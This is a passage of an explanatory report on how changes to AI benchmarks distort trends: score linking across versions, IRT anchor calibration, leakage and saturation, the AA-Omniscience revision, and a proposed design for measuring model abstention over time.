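In June 1988, a panel of experts concluded that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the drop, and thought these changes might have hurt poorer students most. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported one dissent, from Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, who argued that the declines were real.

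NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of its technical documentation, concludes from the episode that differences in the surrounding questions or in time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when analysts measure small changes over time. Pupils therefore need to answer the same questions under the same conditions. For a language model, those conditions include the prompt, the reply limit and the effort setting.

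### Slope, scale and power in Costa's audit

Costa's audit covers public records of AI progress up to 12 August 2026 and examines links between versions of two benchmarks. For each link, Costa took the systems with scores on both versions and fitted a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score

If the slope β is 1, the new version raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same. If β is above 1, the gaps widen.

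METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes about half the time. Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this measure using seven models that had both scores. On a scale where each unit is a doubling, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old version therefore differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

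The difference between versions could distort a trend considerably. If horizons doubled every six months on version 1.0, they would double about every five months on version 1.1. A chart that used the old version for early models and the new one for later models would show progress speeding up, even if it had not.

Leaving out each system in turn gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so the result does not depend on any one system. However, the interval only just excludes 1, and the method assumes the old scores have no error.

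The other link, between MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, shows how much a slope depends on the scale. Costa used the same six systems each time:

| Scale for both scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (log odds) | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

An invented example shows why the slopes differ. Suppose a new test is exactly one logit harder than the old one for every model. Models that scored 80% and 90% on the old test would score about 60% and 77% on the new one. The gap between them is the same in logits, so the slope on that scale is 1. In raw percentages, the gap grows from 10 points to 17, so the slope is 1.7. On the logarithmic scale, the slope is about 2.2. Anyone who claims that a new test spreads models further apart therefore has to say which scale they used.

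Costa presents this second link as a stress test rather than a way to convert scores. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options than MMLU, and it requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same construct.

Both links also have low statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With six or seven systems, Costa's links reach that level only when the true slope differs from 1 by about 25%. If the true slope were the 0.976 that Costa observed for MMLU on the logit scale, the power would be only about 6%. The 95% interval for that slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the estimate is weak evidence that MMLU-Pro shifts every score by the same amount.

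Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 common systems for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A departure of that size matters over a long trend. With a slope of 1.1, a 32-fold rise in time horizon on the old version would be a 45-fold rise on the new one.

The number of common systems needed also depends on which ones evaluators choose. If their old scores are close together, a small error in one score can tilt the line linking old scores to new ones. Costa therefore recommends choosing common systems from several families and across the whole range of old scores.

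These links are for measures of capability. An abstention rate would need its own link, because a revision could make questions harder without changing how often models decline them, or the reverse.

### Fixed-parameter calibration

Common items can link a series of tests. A simple approach, called concurrent calibration, re-estimates every item's parameters and every model's ability whenever a new benchmark is added. The computation grows with each addition, and the scale shifts, so old ability estimates are no longer comparable with new ones.

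Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), avoid this with fixed-parameter calibration, a standard method in school testing. It works as follows:

1. Fit an IRT model to the first benchmark, using answers from a pool of reference models. Habba and colleagues use a version of the two-parameter model that allows several abilities.
2. Group the questions by their estimated parameters and keep the most typical question from each group as an anchor.
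3. When a new benchmark arrives, estimate its questions' parameters while keeping those of the existing anchors fixed. This puts the new questions on the old scale. Then choose anchors from the new benchmark too.
4. Give a new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities from them, and predict its score on all the questions.

The researchers tested this on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. Errors stayed low as the researchers added datasets.

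Much of this accuracy was possible without IRT. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking predicted with IRT had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.91 for a ranking by average score on 100 random questions. IRT's advantage was larger with 25 questions per dataset (0.88 against 0.82). On MMLU with 100 questions, both methods reached 0.98.

The choice of anchors mattered more. Errors were substantially larger when the researchers kept the questions with the highest discrimination instead of a representative set. The method also needs many reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 and reliable with about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU.

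An average error of 2 to 3 points is acceptable for a rough ranking but too large for measuring a trend in which successive releases differ by one or two points. The experiment also varied the order in which datasets arrived, so it provides little evidence on whether anchors stay equally difficult for models trained years later.

The method treats the anchors' old parameters as correct, so leaked anchors bias its estimates. Suppose 20 of 100 similar anchors leak and become one logit easier for a new generation of models. The generation's estimated ability rises by about 0.2 logits. On a new dataset where these models would really score 50%, the method predicts 55%, even though none of that dataset's questions leaked. If analysts then use these models to calibrate the new dataset, its questions will seem 0.2 logits harder than they are, and the error will affect the estimated ability of every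 model that answers them later. Choosing anchors by how stable they look in the same answers is circular, as earlier examples of DIF tests showed.

Anchor questions can become easier or harder even if they haven't leaked. Florida's third-grade reading scores jumped in 2006, after the state's testing programme had moved the anchor questions to different places in the test. Buros, a testing centre that reviewed the results, found that these questions had become easier than expected and called the move by far the most likely explanation for the jump.

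Anchors also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test data private made little difference. In the two-parameter model, an item that an AI model has a 98% chance of getting right carries about a thirteenth as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating item that it has a 50% chance of getting right. Evaluators therefore have to add harder anchors while some models still get the old ones wrong.

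### The revision of AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026 and describes the changes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and updated others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The company states that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

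Removing saturated questions can greatly change some measures and leave others unchanged. Suppose a model answers 4,200 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on 600. An evaluator then removes 2,000 questions that every model gets right.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Index (correct minus wrong) | 50 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 67% | 67% |

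The model's answers are the same in both columns. The hallucination rate stays the same because its formula excludes correct answers, and the evaluator removed only questions that the model got right.

According to a secondary site, however, the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, fell from 15.1% to 4.3% with the revision, while other models' rates changed little. Artificial Analysis itself reports a rate of 4% for Argon at its high effort setting on version 1.1, which agrees with the later figure.

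The test changed between the two figures. A change of grader probably did not cause the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna had been grading the benchmark since August. Artificial Analysis attributes the generally lower index scores on version 1.1 to the new dataset, "not model regression". In its description of the revision, it does not mention Argon or report any change to the model or its settings.

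The example shows that removing saturated questions can't explain Argon's drop, but correcting faulty questions might still explain it. A model that answers only when it is confident makes few real mistakes, so wrong answer keys can account for a large share of its recorded errors. In an invented case, two models take a 100-question test with four wrong answer keys, and both can answer those four questions correctly.

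| | Cautious model | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained before the correction | 60, 6, 34 | 60, 34, 6 |
| Hallucination rate before | 15% | 85% |
| Correct, wrong, abstained after the correction | 64, 2, 34 | 64, 30, 6 |
| Hallucination rate after | 6% | 83% |

Correcting four answer keys cuts the cautious model's rate by more than half and barely affects the other model's. That resembles what happened to Argon, though it doesn't prove faulty questions were the cause. Argon's drop is too large to be sampling error on thousands of questions, but it could also come from different effort settings or from an update Google made to the model between the runs.

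The published account shows that the test changed, but not whether the model or its settings changed too, so the drop should not count as evidence that Argon became more reliable. Artificial Analysis could settle this by comparing Argon's answers in both runs on the questions whose wording did not change. If the rate on those questions is the same in both runs, the revised questions caused the drop.

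The company already charts models' index scores on both versions, so it could also publish a proper link between them by reporting the slope and its uncertainty for each measure, including abstention.

### A design for a comparable abstention trend

Suppose a research group wants to know whether newer models decline more of the questions they can't answer. It could avoid most linking problems by running old and new models on the same test. This design uses 2,000 short factual questions and about 30 models from several developers, including open-weight models that the group can keep and rerun in later years.

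Half of the questions come from an existing benchmark. The group writes the other half after the newest model finishes training and keeps them private, so that they can serve as anchors chosen in advance. These new questions should cover facts that were well documented before the oldest model's training ended. Otherwise the older models would be at a disadvantage unrelated to their willingness to abstain. If the newer models' lead is much larger on the existing questions than on the new ones, the existing questions may have leaked.

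Each model answers every question under four instructions. One requires a best guess. The other three allow the model to abstain and state that a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns nothing. Each of these three also states the matching confidence threshold (50%, 75% or 90%), because models in earlier experiments responded more clearly to a stated threshold than to a penalty alone. The group repeats 400 of the questions with four other wordings of each instruction to check whether the result depends on the wording.

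The group asks every question in a new conversation, with the same limit on reply length for all models. The limit must be high enough for reasoning models to finish. The group also records which model produced each reply so that it can exclude answers from a fallback model.

A single grader marks all the replies in one batch. An open-weight grader is preferable because the group can keep a copy. Artificial Analysis had to replace its first AA-Omniscience grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, after Google deprecated it. People should check a sample of the grades for both generations, since a grader may misread older models' replies more often than newer models' replies.

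The table shows invented results per 100 questions for one pair of models with a penalty of 3.

| Outcome | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when forced to answer | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong when forced to answer | 50 | 40 |
| Correct answers withheld when abstention is allowed | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong answers withheld when abstention is allowed | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong answers still given | 35 | 16 |

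Each model withholds 10% of its correct answers. The older model withholds 30% of its wrong answers and the newer one 60%. The newer model is therefore better at separating wrong answers from correct ones, and does not just withhold more of both.

The group can also divide the fall in errors, from 35 to 16, between knowledge and abstention. If the newer model had withheld only 30% of its 40 wrong answers, as the older model did, it would have given 28. Greater knowledge then accounts for 7 of the 19 fewer errors, and better abstention for the other 12. Applying the changes in the opposite order attributes 4 to knowledge and 15 to abstention, so the group should report both results.

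This calculation assumes that a model would give the same answer whether or not it could abstain. The group can check this on the questions that the model answers when allowed to abstain. Because the two models get different questions wrong, the group should also compare them on the questions that both get wrong when forced to answer.

Other researchers can check these calculations only if the group releases its results question by question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be the norm. It shows that models released after June 2024 scored much higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 did on the easier MMLU. Readers can't tell from the totals whether ability, saturation or leaked questions caused this rise. To show that detailed releases are feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of over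 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The archive stores the original question separately from the exact text given to the model, and records the model's settings, its reply and the score.

Publishing the questions makes leaks more likely. For each question still in use, the group could instead release an identifier, the full reply and the grade, after removing any details that reveal the question. It could publish the text when it retires the question. Outsiders could test sets of questions for differential item functioning (DIF) without the text, though they would need it to explain any DIF they found.

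The cost is manageable. Asking 2,000 questions under four instructions, plus the extra wordings for 400 of them, takes 14,400 replies per model, or 432,000 for 30 models. That would cost about $4,300 at one cent per reply, or about $43,000 at ten cents per reply if the models reason at length. Grading and human checks would add to this. The group could save money by using fewer wordings, but without the forced answers it could not separate knowledge from abstention.

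Withdrawn models are a harder problem, because evaluators cannot rerun a closed model after its developer shuts it down. If someone saved the model's full replies and the exact prompt, evaluators can give newer models the same prompt and grade both sets of replies together. This comparison is fair for that prompt, but it doesn't show how the withdrawn model would have answered if forced to, so evaluators can only set upper and lower limits on what it knew. To avoid future gaps, they would have to run the whole design on each model while its developer still offers it.
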